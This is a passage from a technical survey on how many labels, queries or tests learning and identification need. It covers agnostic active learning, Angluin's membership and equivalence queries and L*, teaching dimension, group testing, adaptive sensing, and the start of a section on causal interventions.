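One way to avoid needing quadratically many labels is to accept an error that is a constant multiple of $\beta$. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an algorithm for this goal. If any algorithm can reach an error of order $\beta$ with $m^*$ labels for a given class and distribution of inputs, this one can do so with $O(m^*\log|H|)$. For 1,000 hypotheses, the logarithm is about 7. The bound is small only when $m^*$ is small.

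The constant matters, though. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) studies decision stumps, which split once on a single feature. It uses Kääriäinen's coin to show that guaranteeing an error of at most $(1+\epsilon)\beta$ takes at least order $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ labels. This agrees with the earlier bound, where an excess error of $\epsilon\beta$ gives $\beta^2/(\epsilon\beta)^2 = 1/\epsilon^2$. Coming within 10% of the best error therefore takes at least order 100 labels, and within 1% at least order 10,000, however small $\beta$ is.

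A learner can also abstain when an input's label is close to a coin toss. Suppose there is only one input, and abstaining counts as 0.4 of an error, slightly better than a random guess. Call the amount by which the more likely label's probability exceeds 1/2 the lean. A learner that must answer and be within $\epsilon = 0.001$ of the best error may need 1.3 million labels, because a lean barely above 0.0005 matters. A learner that may abstain can request about 270 labels, answer with the majority if it exceeds 55%, and otherwise abstain. If the lean is above 0.1, this learner chooses the more likely label at least 95% of the time. If the lean is smaller, abstaining counts as no more error than the best possible answer would, and the chance of choosing the less likely label is at most 5%. The number of labels doesn't depend on $\epsilon$.

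Zhu turns this idea into an efficient algorithm that needs exponentially fewer labels, without assuming that noisy inputs are rare. The saving comes from changing the goal so that the rule can decline to classify some inputs. A clinic using such a rule would still have to decide what to do with the unclassified patients, and if they make up half of all patients, the rule may not be very useful.

The third way is to ask about more than one label at a time. Asking "are most labels in this group 1?" reveals which way a coin is biased in one query, however small the bias. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* studies threshold statistical queries, which ask whether an average over the labeled data exceeds a given value. For linear separators with Massart noise, the number of queries its algorithm needs grows only as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, on any dataset. With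 agnostic noise, every method needs at least order $1/\epsilon$ queries, even for the needle class. These query counts are comparable with label counts only if someone can measure the average directly. If an annotator has to label the whole group to answer one query, the learner saves no labeling.

### Gains measured on real data

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with 2,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Their learner used linear separators and went through the training images one at a time. It reached almost the same test error as a learner that was given every label, while requesting fewer than a third of the labels.

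They tested a simpler version on five standard datasets. It trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the training data and was more likely to request an example's label if the trees disagreed about it.

| Dataset | Labels requested | Error with chosen labels | Error with all labels | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40.0% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 2,000 |
| letter | 75.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 6,000 |
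| pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% | 230 |
| spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 1,380 |
| yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% | 500 |

The number of labels fell by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5, a modest gain, as the agnostic bound would suggest for error rates of 9% to 29%. The differences in error are mostly too small to interpret. The largest, on pima, amounts to seven test cases.

The comparison may also overstate the method's advantage, because the passive learner received every label in the training set rather than a random sample the same size as the active learner's. If the error had already levelled off, a random 40% of the labels in the adult dataset might have done about as well. These datasets are also small by current standards, and the trees that guided the requests never learned from the new labels, so the results are weak evidence of how much a large neural network would gain.

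## Designing the test case instead of picking one from a pool

In a membership query, the experimenter composes an input and learns whether it is a member of the set on which the rule gives 1. Composing inputs instead of picking them from a pool sometimes takes exponentially fewer experiments.

Suppose an alarm has 20 switches and sounds only when certain switches are in certain positions, for example when switch 3 is on and switch 8 is off. A rule of this form is a conjunction. The experimenter starts from a setting known to sound the alarm and flips only switch 1. If the alarm stops, the rule requires switch 1 to be in its original position. If it keeps sounding, switch 1 doesn't matter. Doing this for each switch, always starting from the known setting, identifies the rule in 20 tests. No method can guarantee this with fewer, because $2^{20}$ rules fit the known setting, one for each set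 of switches that might matter. The tests don't have to be adaptive, so all 20 can be chosen in advance.

A pool would rarely contain the inputs this requires. There are about a million settings, so a pool of 10,000 random ones has about a 1% chance of including any particular setting.

The known setting saves far more than 20 tests. If the rule fixes all 20 switches, the alarm sounds at only one setting, and finding it can take 1,048,575 tests.

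### Asking whether a whole hypothesis is right

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) added a second type of query that can provide this help. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis. The reply either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. If the learner proposes that the alarm never sounds, the counterexample is a setting at which it does, and 20 tests are then enough to identify the system. This doesn't violate the counting bound, because one counterexample can provide 20 bits of information.

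The approach extends to rules with several alternatives. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever all the switches in any one of $m$ groups are on. The learner proposes the rule made up of the groups found so far, and a counterexample is a setting in which some undiscovered group is fully on. The learner then turns switches off one at a time, turning a switch back on if the alarm stops, until only one group is left on. For $n$ switches, Angluin shows that this takes at most $m+1$ equivalence queries and $mn$ tests. With three groups among 20 switches, the limits are 4 queries and 60 tests. If the replies to equivalence queries are only "yes" or "no", the number of queries needed can grow exponentially. With 20 switches and 11 groups, some rules need at least 1,023 queries.

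An expert who can classify single cases may be unable to check a whole hypothesis. Angluin's substitute is to compare the hypothesis with the system on random examples and accept it if they all agree. A hypothesis with error above $\epsilon$ survives $q$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^q$. If the $i$-th check may fail with probability $\delta/2^i$, the total chance of failure stays below $\delta$, and that check needs

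$$q_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

examples. At $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first check takes up to 3,689 examples, and the limit rises by 693 with each further check. The learner then ends with a hypothesis that is probably within $\epsilon$ of the truth, not an exact one, and the number of labels is again of order $1/\epsilon$. Counting an equivalence query as a single experiment can therefore hide most of the cost.

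### Learning a machine with hidden states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a sequence of letters, each letter moves it to its next state, and the outcome is 1 or 0 depending on the state it ends in. An experiment runs one sequence from the starting state and returns only the outcome, so the experimenter never sees the states.

Angluin's L* algorithm identifies such a machine with both kinds of query. The learner keeps a list of access words, which are sequences that lead to different states, and a list of test words that distinguish those states. It extends every access word by each possible letter, then appends each test word and records the outcomes. If an extended word's outcomes differ from those of every access word, it leads to a new state, and the learner adds it to the access words. Once every extended word matches an access word, the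 matches show where each letter leads from each known state, and the learner proposes the resulting automaton in an equivalence query.

The learner uses a counterexample to find the letter at which its automaton first goes wrong. It replaces the counterexample's first $i$ letters with the access word for the state they reach in its automaton, and tests whether the outcome changes. Binary search over $i$ finds the faulty letter, which gives a new access word and a new test word.

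*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, works through a small example. The unknown system can be pictured as a box with buttons a and b whose light is on when the number of b presses leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4. The light is off at the start and after one press of either button, so the learner's first hypothesis has one state, in which the light is always off. The counterexample is bbb. Two more presses of b turn the light on after b but not from the start, so b leads to a second state. The light never comes on in the two-state hypothesis either, so bbb refutes it too and reveals a third state, reached by bb. The learner then finds that bbb turns the light on, unlike the sequences that reach the three known states, which gives a fourth state and the correct automaton. The run takes 3 equivalence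 queries and tests 19 different sequences.

The algorithm needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and about $m^2(1+k)+m\log_2 n$ tests to identify an automaton with $m$ states and an alphabet of $k$ letters, when counterexamples have at most $n$ letters.

Tests alone can't always identify an automaton efficiently. A lock that opens only for one sequence of 20 presses on two buttons is an automaton with 22 states. Finding that sequence can take up to 1,048,575 tests, even if the experimenter knows the number of states. If L* can also use equivalence queries, it needs fewer than 1,600 tests, as long as no counterexample is longer than 20 letters. If the number of states has no known limit, no finite set of tests is enough, because infinitely many automata fit any finite set of outcomes (University of Warsaw lecture notes).

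Equivalence queries alone don't make the number of queries polynomial either. Angluin (1990) proved this in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* for the case where each proposal must be an automaton of moderate size. She constructed sets of target automata for which every such proposal has a counterexample that rules out only a tiny fraction of the targets.

A presentation at the Topos Institute (2022) shows models that L* produced of a Visa debit card and of the Windows 8 implementation of TCP, an internet protocol. Nobody can directly confirm that a model of such a system is correct, so in practice further tests have to replace the equivalence queries.

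### What a teacher would have to show

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns define the teaching dimension of a class as the number of examples that a helpful teacher who knows the system must show, in the worst case, to single it out from the rest of the class. A learner needs at least that many tests in the worst case, because a teacher could show the learner's tests and their outcomes as examples.

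But it may need many more. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hypotheses, each of which gives 1 on a different input and 0 on the rest. The teaching dimension is 1, because the teacher only has to show the input that gives 1. The extended teaching dimension, $E$, corrects for this by also considering labelings that no hypothesis in the class produces. Each labeling has a smallest set of inputs on which at most one hypothesis agrees with it, and $E$ is the size of the largest such set. For the labeling "always 0", the set must include all but one of the inputs, so $E=999$.

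$E$ is a lower bound on the number of tests because an adversary can answer according to the worst labeling, and the learner can't stop while two hypotheses agree with all the answers.

There is also an upper bound. The learner gives each input the label that most surviving hypotheses assign to it, and tests a set of at most $E$ inputs on which at most one hypothesis agrees with this majority labeling. If every outcome matches the majority, at most one hypothesis is left. If some outcome doesn't, at least half of the hypotheses drop out. This takes about $E\log_2|H|$ tests in all. Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, and Mikhail Moshkov improved the bound. In the form that Bshouty and Makhoul (2018), in *On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, give it, the number $Q$ of membership queries satisfies

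$$\max\{E,\log_2|H|\}\;\le\; Q\;\le\; E+\frac{E}{\log_2 E}\log_2|H|$$

for $E\ge 2$. With a million hypotheses and $E=16$, $Q$ is between 20 and 96. For some classes, the upper bound gives the right order.

When equivalence queries are also available, the number of queries needed depends on how many labels it takes to prove that no small hypothesis fits. Hegedüs and, independently, Lisa Hellerstein and her co-authors in *How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996) showed that a polynomial number of queries is enough exactly when such proofs are always short. They are short for automata. Proving that a machine has more than 22 states takes at most 506 outcomes, one for each pairing of 23 access words with at most 22 test words.

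### A line that is easier to find away from the data

Wang and Dughmi compare intervals on a line with half-planes, rules that give 1 on one side of a straight line in the plane. Both classes have an infinite star number, so both need order $1/\epsilon$ labels in the worst case when the learner picks from a pool. If the learner can construct its own points, half-planes need only order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels, while intervals still need order $1/\epsilon$.

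If the pool lies on an arc, a straight cut can separate any single point from the rest, just as a tiny interval can on a line. But the cut also passes through the empty space around the arc, where testing a composed point can reveal which side of the cut it is on. An interval on a line has no such surrounding space to test, and every composed point outside a tiny interval returns 0.

If inputs are spread evenly over a square, testing the four corners shows which sides the boundary crosses, and bisection along those sides finds the crossing points. That takes 24 tests for $\epsilon=0.001$. But if the inputs instead all lie extremely close to the boundary, no fixed precision would be enough.

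Wang and Dughmi handle every distribution by drawing a random sample of order $(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\epsilon)$ unlabelled points and working out all their labels. The learner starts from a centerpoint, a location for which every half-plane containing it also contains at least a third of the sample, and rescales the plane so that the centerpoint is the middle of a square containing all the points. It then tests the corners of the square. If three corners have the same label, so does everything in the triangle they form, which contains at least a third of the sample. Otherwise, two neighbouring corners have label 1 and the other two have label 0, and the learner tests the centerpoint and the midpoints of the two sides that the boundary crosses. If the axes are chosen well, the tested points that share the centerpoint's label enclose at least a twelfth of the sample.

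Each round therefore takes at most seven tests and determines the labels of at least a twelfth of the remaining points. A sample of 20,000 points needs at most about 800 tests and one of 40 million about 1,400, while a pool-based learner might have to label nearly every point on an arc. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) cites a result that order $d\log n$ composed tests are enough to label $n$ points in $d$ dimensions.

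The star number fails here because it depends only on labels within a given set of points. Wang and Dughmi also let the teacher compose examples. To settle the labels of any large sample, the teacher then needs at most eight examples for half-planes in the plane, but still nearly one per point for intervals. This measure fits both cases, but they found a class where it is misleading. Each hypothesis in that class has a flat boundary, whose height encodes a serial number, and a bump in one of $k$ places. A teacher can identify the serial number with two points, one just above the boundary and one just below. A learner has to find the bump, and because its place changes with every step in the serial number, narrowing the number down to a range hardly helps. With $k=1{,}000$, a learner needs more than 250 tests for an even chance of finding the bump, and missing it can mean an error of 0.001.

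If some constant number of tests, fixed in advance, can always halve the labelings still possible on a sample of $m$ points, then order $\log m$ tests are enough to identify the labels. They conjecture the converse, that whenever order $\log m$ tests are enough, a constant number can always halve the remaining labelings. They prove this only when the number of tests is within a constant of $\log_2 m$.

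In some finite classes, the useful tests come late. For example, suppose a prize is in one drawer among 20 cabinets with about a million drawers each. Twenty tests find the right cabinet, and 20 more read the binary digits of the drawer number, but digit tests on the wrong cabinets always return 0. Forty tests are enough to identify the drawer among 21 million, but even halving the possibilities takes at least ten. Nobody knows whether useful tests can come arbitrarily late in an infinite class.

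### When composed inputs reveal little

The half-plane result assumes that the system follows a straight boundary everywhere, including where no real input falls. Suppose all real inputs lie on the arc and a straight cut labels them correctly, but the system returns 0 everywhere else. The best hypothesis still has no error, because the other inputs never occur. But the composed points off the arc all return 0, so they give no information about the cut, and the learner must again test the arc point by point. Vitaly Feldman proved a general form of this limitation in 2009. In agnostic learning with an arbitrary distribution of inputs, any class that can be learned efficiently with membership queries can also be learned efficiently from random examples alone.

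Membership queries can still help if the distribution is known. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) studies a function of $d$ variables that is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises in proportion to the distance on the other, with inputs from a Gaussian distribution. Only nonzero outcomes give much information about the function's slope and direction. If the function is nonzero on a fraction $p$ of inputs, random inputs produce such an outcome about once every $1/p$ tests. A learner that designs its own inputs needs to find only one by chance, and can then test points near it.

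Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs order $d+1/p$ queries, or $d+1/\epsilon$ if that is smaller. For $d=100$ and $p=0.001$, that is about 1,100 queries when $\epsilon$ is small. A pool-based learner needs order $d/p$, or 100,000, unless its pool is enormous. The algorithm tolerates arbitrary errors in the outcomes, but it guarantees only an error within a constant multiple of the best possible, plus $\epsilon$. It is nearly unavoidable that finding the first nonzero outcome takes order $1/p$ queries, so a function that is almost always zero still takes many queries to learn.

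Composed inputs can also be hard for a person to label. Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang found in 1992 that many of the handwritten characters their learner composed were hybrids that people couldn't recognize. Bisection makes this likely, because an image halfway between a 3 and a 5 looks like neither. Angluin had already noted that it may be difficult for a learner to generate a realistic X-ray with just the features a query requires.

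Kontonis and colleagues ask about whole regions of the pool instead of composing inputs, for example "are all the points in this region labelled 1?". In the plane, two lines can divide the pool into quarters. A straight boundary can cross at most three of them, so at least one quarter has a single label, and finding it takes at most eight questions. Repeating this on the remaining points labels a pool of 20,000 with at most about 280 questions, but the person answering must be able to judge a whole region at once.

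## Finding the few components that matter: group testing and sparse signals

Testing items in groups saves the most tests when only a few of many items matter. In group testing, an experimenter wants to find the $k$ active items among $n$. A pooled test takes any set of items and returns 1 if at least one of them is active. Robert Dorfman introduced the idea in 1943, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis. A laboratory could mix blood from several recruits and clear all of them with one negative test.

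If 10 of 10,000 items are active, the counting bound implies that no method can be certain of finding them with fewer than 112 tests, because $\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{10}$ is 111.1. With 100 tests, the chance of success is at most about 1 in 2,200.

### Splitting pools adaptively

A simple adaptive method repeatedly halves the collection until it finds one active item, removes that item and starts again with the rest. Each search takes at most 14 tests, so ten searches take at most 140. The early tests in each search provide very little information. A random half of the collection contains at least one of ten active items 99.9% of the time, so testing it yields only about 0.01 bits.

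F. K. Hwang published a better method in 1972. The experimenter picks a pool size that makes positive and negative results about equally likely, adjusted to a power of 2 so that the pool can be halved repeatedly. Here the pool has 512 items. The first test is negative 59% of the time, in which case the experimenter discards all 512. If it is positive, they test 256 of them, then half of whichever part must contain an active item, and so on. Nine of these halving tests isolate one active item. The experimenter then returns the other items that no negative test has cleared to the collection and draws a new pool.

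Each active item takes ten tests, one for the pool and nine for the search, which makes 100 in all. Each negative pool removes 512 inactive items, so at most 19 pools can be negative. The total is therefore at most 119 tests, and averages about 113 if the active items are in random positions.

Hwang's full method also changes the pool size as fewer items remain. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, state that it needs at most $\log_2\binom{n}{k}+k$ tests in general, or 121 in this example. When active items are rare, the extra $k$ is small compared with the counting bound, so each test yields close to 1 bit. Later variants reduced the extra to about $0.255k$, according to Aldridge and colleagues.

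The experimenter needs a rough value of $k$ to choose the pool size. Estimating $k$ to within a fixed percentage takes few adaptive tests, because the number needed grows only like $\log\log k$.

### Fixing the pools in advance

A laboratory that runs its tests in parallel must choose all the pools before it sees any results, and it may need far more tests if it also wants certainty. Suppose up to $k$ items may be active, and every pool that contains a particular item also contains at least one of a fixed set of $k-1$ others. If those others are all active, every pool containing the item is positive whether or not the item is active, so the laboratory can't tell which is the case. The design must therefore include, for every item and every choice of $k-1$ others, a pool that contains the item and none of those others.

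This requirement makes the number of tests grow like $k^2$. If an item is in fewer than $k$ pools, one of them must contain it alone, because otherwise one companion from each pool would be enough to hide it. If every item is in fewer than $k$ pools, the design therefore has at least $n$ pools. If not, some item is in at least $k$ pools. Set that item and its pools aside. The remaining pools must satisfy the same requirement with $k-2$ others in place of $k-1$, so the next item to set aside is in at least $k-1$ of them, and so on. The total is at least

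$$k+(k-1)+\dots+1=\frac{k(k+1)}{2},$$

unless the design has about as many pools as items.

For 100 active items among 10,000, this gives 5,050 tests, and a sharper version that Aldridge and colleagues cite gives about 8,600. Hwang's adaptive method needs at most 903. In the other direction, a random design with on the order of $k^2\log n$ tests can be certain to work, and about 2,600 tests are enough for ten active items.

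Accepting a small chance of error eliminates most of these tests. Suppose the experimenter puts each item in each pool independently with probability $1/k$, clears every item that appears in a negative pool, and declares the rest active. With $k=10$, the chance that a pool contains a given inactive item and no active ones is $0.1\times0.9^{10}$, or about 3.5%. The item remains uncleared after $T$ tests with probability about $e^{-0.0355T}$. With 9,990 inactive items, the expected number wrongly declared active falls to 0.05 at 344 tests.

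Better designs come close to the counting bound if active items are rare enough. What eventually stops them is masking. An active item is masked if every pool it is in also contains another active item, because the outcomes would then be the same without it. Suppose each item is in $L$ pools and half of all pools are positive. Each of an item's pools is free of other active items about half the time, so the item is masked with probability about $2^{-L}$. With $k$ active items, some will be masked unless $L$ is at least about $\log_2 k$. Half of the pools are negative when they contain $\ln 2\approx0.69$ active items on average, so $kL=T\ln 2$, and therefore

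$$T\ge\frac{k\log_2 k}{\ln 2}.$$

The counting bound is roughly $k\log_2(n/k)$ tests. If $k=n^\alpha$, masking requires more tests than counting once $\alpha$ exceeds $\ln 2/(1+\ln 2)\approx0.409$. For 10,000 items, this threshold is about 43 active ones. Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and Loick proved that, to leading order, the larger of the two bounds is both sufficient and necessary for fixed designs. Below the threshold, fixed pools therefore need no more tests than adaptive ones, to leading order. If the experimenter assigns items to pools independently at random, some active items end up in unusually few pools, and the threshold drops to $\alpha=1/3$, or about 22 active items.

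| Active items among 10,000 | Counting bound | Hwang's adaptive method, at most | Fixed pools, small chance of error | Fixed pools, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112 | 121 | About 110 | Between 112 and 2,600 |
| 100 | 804 | 903 | About 960 | At least 8,600 |
| 1,000 | 4,684 | 5,683 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |

The fourth column uses formulas for very large $n$, so it is only a rough guide at this size. The optimal design that also allows fast decoding may not be practical, and Aldridge and colleagues know of no attempt to implement it.

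### Does adaptivity help?

*Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* (Aldridge, 2012) concluded that adaptive testing "does not help much". Aldridge adapted Shannon's proof that feedback doesn't increase a channel's capacity to show that adaptive designs obey the same lower bound on the number of tests that Atia and Saligrama had proved for non-adaptive ones. The best non-adaptive designs then known used more tests than this bound required, so adaptive designs could still need fewer, and Aldridge left that question open. He also noted that adaptivity clearly helps when no error is allowed.

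Aldridge (2015), in *The Capacity of Bernoulli Nonadaptive Group Testing*, proved that independent random pools need more tests than the best adaptive method when $\alpha$ is above 1/3. To his knowledge, this was the first lower bound in group testing to improve on the counting bound. The later theorem of Coja-Oghlan et al. showed that every fixed design needs more tests than the best adaptive method when $\alpha$ is above 0.409. For very large $n$, the best fixed design then needs $\alpha/((1-\alpha)\ln 2)$ times as many tests, which is 1.4 times at $\alpha=0.5$ and 4.3 times at $\alpha=0.75$. The 2012 conclusion therefore holds when active items are rare and a small chance of error is acceptable.

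Adaptive testing also gives better partial results when tests run out early. An experimenter who stops Hwang's method halfway has typically found about half of the active items. With independent random pools, half of them positive, slightly more than $k\log_2(n/k)$ tests are enough to find nearly all the active items when $n$ is large, but with slightly fewer, no analysis can identify more than a tiny fraction of them.

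### Many active items, and unreliable tests

Pooling stops being useful when too many items are active. Suppose each item is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the experimenter tests two together. A negative result shows that both are inactive, so one test is enough. After a positive result, the experimenter tests the first item. If it is inactive, the second must be active, and two tests are enough. If it is active, the second needs its own test. The average is $1+3p-p^2$ tests, which is less than the 2 needed to test the items separately only if $p$ is below about 0.38. Peter Ungar proved in 1960 that no pooling scheme helps above this value.

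A similar limit holds when the experimenter knows $k$ and wants certainty. Riccio and Colbourn proved that no adaptive method has a better worst case than individual testing if at least 36.9% of the items are active, and the limit is conjectured to be one third. At 36.9%, the counting bound would still allow 5% fewer tests, but no choice of pools can achieve this. If the pools are fixed in advance and any constant fraction of items is active, however small, as many tests as items are needed once $n$ is large enough, even with a small chance of error.

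Laboratories that pooled Covid-19 samples mostly used Dorfman's original scheme, in which each pool is tested once and the members of positive pools are then tested separately. Aldridge and colleagues describe it as effective when roughly 2% to 25% of people are infected. The University of Cambridge used pools of about eight students. At 2% prevalence, if infections are independent, pools of this size require about 27 tests per 100 people, while the information limit is 14.

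If each outcome is wrong with probability $\rho$, the counting bound rises to about $k\log_2(n/k)/I(\rho)$, where $I(\rho)$ is again the capacity of one outcome. A second bound comes from the need to confirm each active item separately. An active item affects the outcome only in pools where it is the only one. If there are too few of these, noise can make the results look as if it were inactive. With $k$ active items, this will probably happen to at least one of them unless each has order $\log k$ such pools, so the total must be at least about

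$$\frac{k\log_2 k}{\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

At $\rho=0.1$, this exceeds the capacity bound once $k$ is above about $n^{0.86}$. Without noise, each adaptive test yields close to 1 bit for every $\alpha$ below 1, but with noise the yield must fall towards zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

*Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) replaces the bisection in Hwang's method with a noisy binary search and tests suspected items repeatedly. For 100 active items among 10,000 and $\rho=0.1$, the leading terms of its best guarantee give about 1,510 tests, compared with a lower bound of about 1,250. In the paper's simulations, adaptive methods used significantly fewer tests than the best non-adaptive ones. The simplest variant performed well despite having the weakest guarantee, so the gap between the guarantee and the lower bound may be due to the proofs rather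 than the methods.

### Weighted sums with noise from the instrument

Some instruments return a number instead of a yes or no. An MRI scanner, for example, records weighted sums of the brightness at every point of an image. Suppose a signal has $n$ components $x_1,\dots,x_n$, of which only $k$ are not zero. The experimenter chooses weights $a_{ij}$ for measurement $i$ and observes

$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j+z_i,$$

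where $z_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared weights in each measurement must add up to at most 1, because the experimenter could otherwise make the noise negligible by using huge weights.

In *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (2013), Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport proved that an experimenter gains little in the worst case by concentrating later measurements where earlier ones hint at a signal. With $m$ measurements, every adaptive method has a mean squared error per component of at least order $k\sigma^2/m$ for some signal. Good non-adaptive methods already achieve order $(k\sigma^2/m)\log n$, so adaptivity can reduce the error by at most about a factor of $\log n$.

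A rough argument shows where the limit comes from. Suppose every active component has size $\mu$. A measurement that gives component $j$ weight $a_{ij}$ provides $a_{ij}^2\mu^2/2\sigma^2$ units of evidence about whether that component is 0 or $\mu$. The squared weights add up to at most $m$ over the whole experiment, so however the experimenter distributes them, the average inactive component gets at most $m/(n-k)$, which is about $m/n$ for a sparse signal. If $\mu$ is below about $\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$, a typical inactive component gets less than half a unit of evidence, too little to show that it is inactive. The experimenter then can't reliably tell which components are active. When $\mu$ is close to this threshold, missing a constant fraction of the $k$ active components adds order $k\mu^2=k\sigma^2n/m$ to the total squared error, or $k\sigma^2/m$ per component.

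With $n=10{,}000$, $m=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, this limit is $\mu\approx3.2$. A non-adaptive experimenter needs a larger signal, because an active component must stand out from the largest of nearly 10,000 random fluctuations. This multiplies the required $\mu$ by about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, to roughly 14.

The theorem concerns the worst signal, whose active components are barely too weak to find. When the signal is strong, adaptive measurements can greatly reduce the error. If $\mu=50$ and $k=10$, for example, an adaptive experimenter can use half of the measurements to locate the ten active components and the other 500 to measure only those ten. The noise variance of each estimate is then 0.02, compared with about 10 if the measurements spread their weight evenly over all components.

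### Distilled sensing

Haupt, Castro and Nowak described a method in 2011 that removes most of the $\log n$ factor, assuming that active components are positive. In each round, the experimenter measures each remaining component separately and discards those with a negative reading. An inactive component has an even chance of surviving a round, so each round removes about half of the inactive components and rarely removes an active one.

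Suppose 10 of 10,000 components have size 3, the rest are 0, and the noise has standard deviation 1. In each round, the experimenter measures every remaining component and discards those with negative readings. An active component gives a negative reading with probability 0.13%, while an inactive one does so half the time. After ten rounds, about ten inactive components remain, and each active one has had only a 1.3% chance of being lost. The ten rounds take only about 20,000 measurements because the number of components roughly halves each time. With 20,000 measurements, a non-adaptive experimenter can measure every component twice, but loses about 13% of the active ones if they also let ten inactive ones through. The adaptive experimenter can also measure more precisely in later rounds, when few components remain. Haupt and his co-authors proved that locating a signal non-adaptively requires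 its size to grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of components, while their adaptive method works if the size grows with $n$ at all, however slowly.

### When the noise is in the signal

In *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery* (2011), Indyk, Price and Woodruff obtained a much larger gain in a similar-looking problem. Their adaptive method needs only order $k\log\log(n/k)$ measurements, while the best non-adaptive method needs order $k\log(n/k)$. This is consistent with the result of Arias-Castro and his co-authors because the noise enters at a different place. Here the instrument is exact, and the noise consists of the many small components that the experimenter doesn't care about. The goal is an error within a constant factor of the combined size of those small components. An experimenter who stops measuring some components also removes their noise, whereas instrument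 noise stays the same however few components the experimenter measures.

Suppose one large component is hidden among many small ones in random order. The experimenter assigns each component a random sign and measures the sum, then measures the sum again with the same signs and each component multiplied by its position number. If the large component dominates, the second result divided by the first is approximately its position. The experimenter keeps only the positions near this estimate. This removes most of the small components, so the next estimate is more precise and lets the experimenter discard a larger fraction of the remaining positions.

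Let $S$ be the squared size of the large component divided by the sum of the squares of the small ones. A pair of measurements locates the large component to within about $1/\sqrt S$ of the current range, which gives $\tfrac12\log_2 S$ bits. Keeping only that part of the range reduces the sum of the small squares to about the same fraction, so $S$ becomes $S^{1.5}$ and the next pair of measurements gives 1.5 times as many bits. Because the number of bits per step grows exponentially, finding one of $n$ positions takes only order $\log\log n$ steps. Price and Woodruff later proved that this order is necessary even for a single component.

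Choosing measurements adaptively reduces the number needed only when $n$ is very large. In this idealized calculation, with $S=4$ at the start, finding one component among a billion takes 7 adaptive steps, or 14 measurements. Non-adaptive measurements yield at most about 1.16 bits each, so the same search takes at least 26. For 10,000 components, both methods take about 12 measurements.

### Convex problems

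All the adaptive gains so far involve hypothesis classes that are not convex, meaning the average of two members can lie outside the class. The average of two signals with ten active components each may have twenty active components. The average of two threshold rules is 1/2 between their thresholds, but a threshold rule outputs only 0 or 1.

Suppose a convex class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the measurements are exact and linear, and the experimenter wants to estimate a quantity that depends linearly on $f$. An example is estimating the integral of a function from its values at chosen points, when its slope is known to stay between $-1$ and $1$. Gal and Micchelli and, independently, Traub and Woźniakowski proved in 1980 that adaptivity then reduces the worst-case error of deterministic methods by at most a factor of 2.

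To prove this, we run the adaptive method on $f=0$, where every outcome is 0, and record the measurements it chooses. Let $h$ be any member of the class for which these measurements also give 0. The method makes the same choices and gives the same answer for $h$ and $-h$, so its error on at least one of them is at least the size of the target quantity for $h$. Let $r$ be the largest value of this size over all such $h$.

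A non-adaptive experimenter can use the same list of measurements for every system and answer with the target quantity of any member of the class that fits the outcomes. If $f$ and $g$ both fit, then $(f-g)/2$ is in the class, and every measurement of it gives 0. The target quantities of $f$ and $g$ therefore differ by at most $2r$, so the non-adaptive error is at most twice the adaptive error. When the error falls in proportion to $1/m$, adaptivity can save at most half the measurements.

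The argument doesn't carry over to methods that choose measurements at random and only need a small error on average. Whether adaptivity could help such methods by more than a constant factor remained open until 2023, when Stefan Heinrich found a linear problem where it helps by a polynomial factor. The problem is to estimate many averages at once. An adaptive method can take a few samples for each average, find where the samples vary most, and take the rest there.

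Kunsch, Novak and Wnuk found another gap between adaptive and non-adaptive methods the same year. In their problem, the absolute values of a vector's $n$ components add up to at most 1, and the experimenter wants to know every component to within a small error. Only a few components can be large, and an adaptive method can locate them using a number of measurements that grows like $\log\log n$. After $m$ measurements, the non-adaptive error can exceed the adaptive one by a factor of order $\sqrt{m/\log m}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 33 for 10,000 measurements.

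## Interventions needed to learn what causes what

In group testing, the experimenter knows that the items affect the test, but in many systems the direction of influence is unknown. A biologist who measures eight genes, for example, may want to learn which genes regulate which others. A causal graph represents the answer with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects directly. In the standard version, the arrows never form a loop.

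In an intervention, the experimenter sets the values of one or more variables, usually at random. This removes every arrow into those variables from the causal graph and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Most researchers in this field count each choice of variables to randomize as one experiment, however many samples it takes to learn the resulting distribution.

### What observation leaves open

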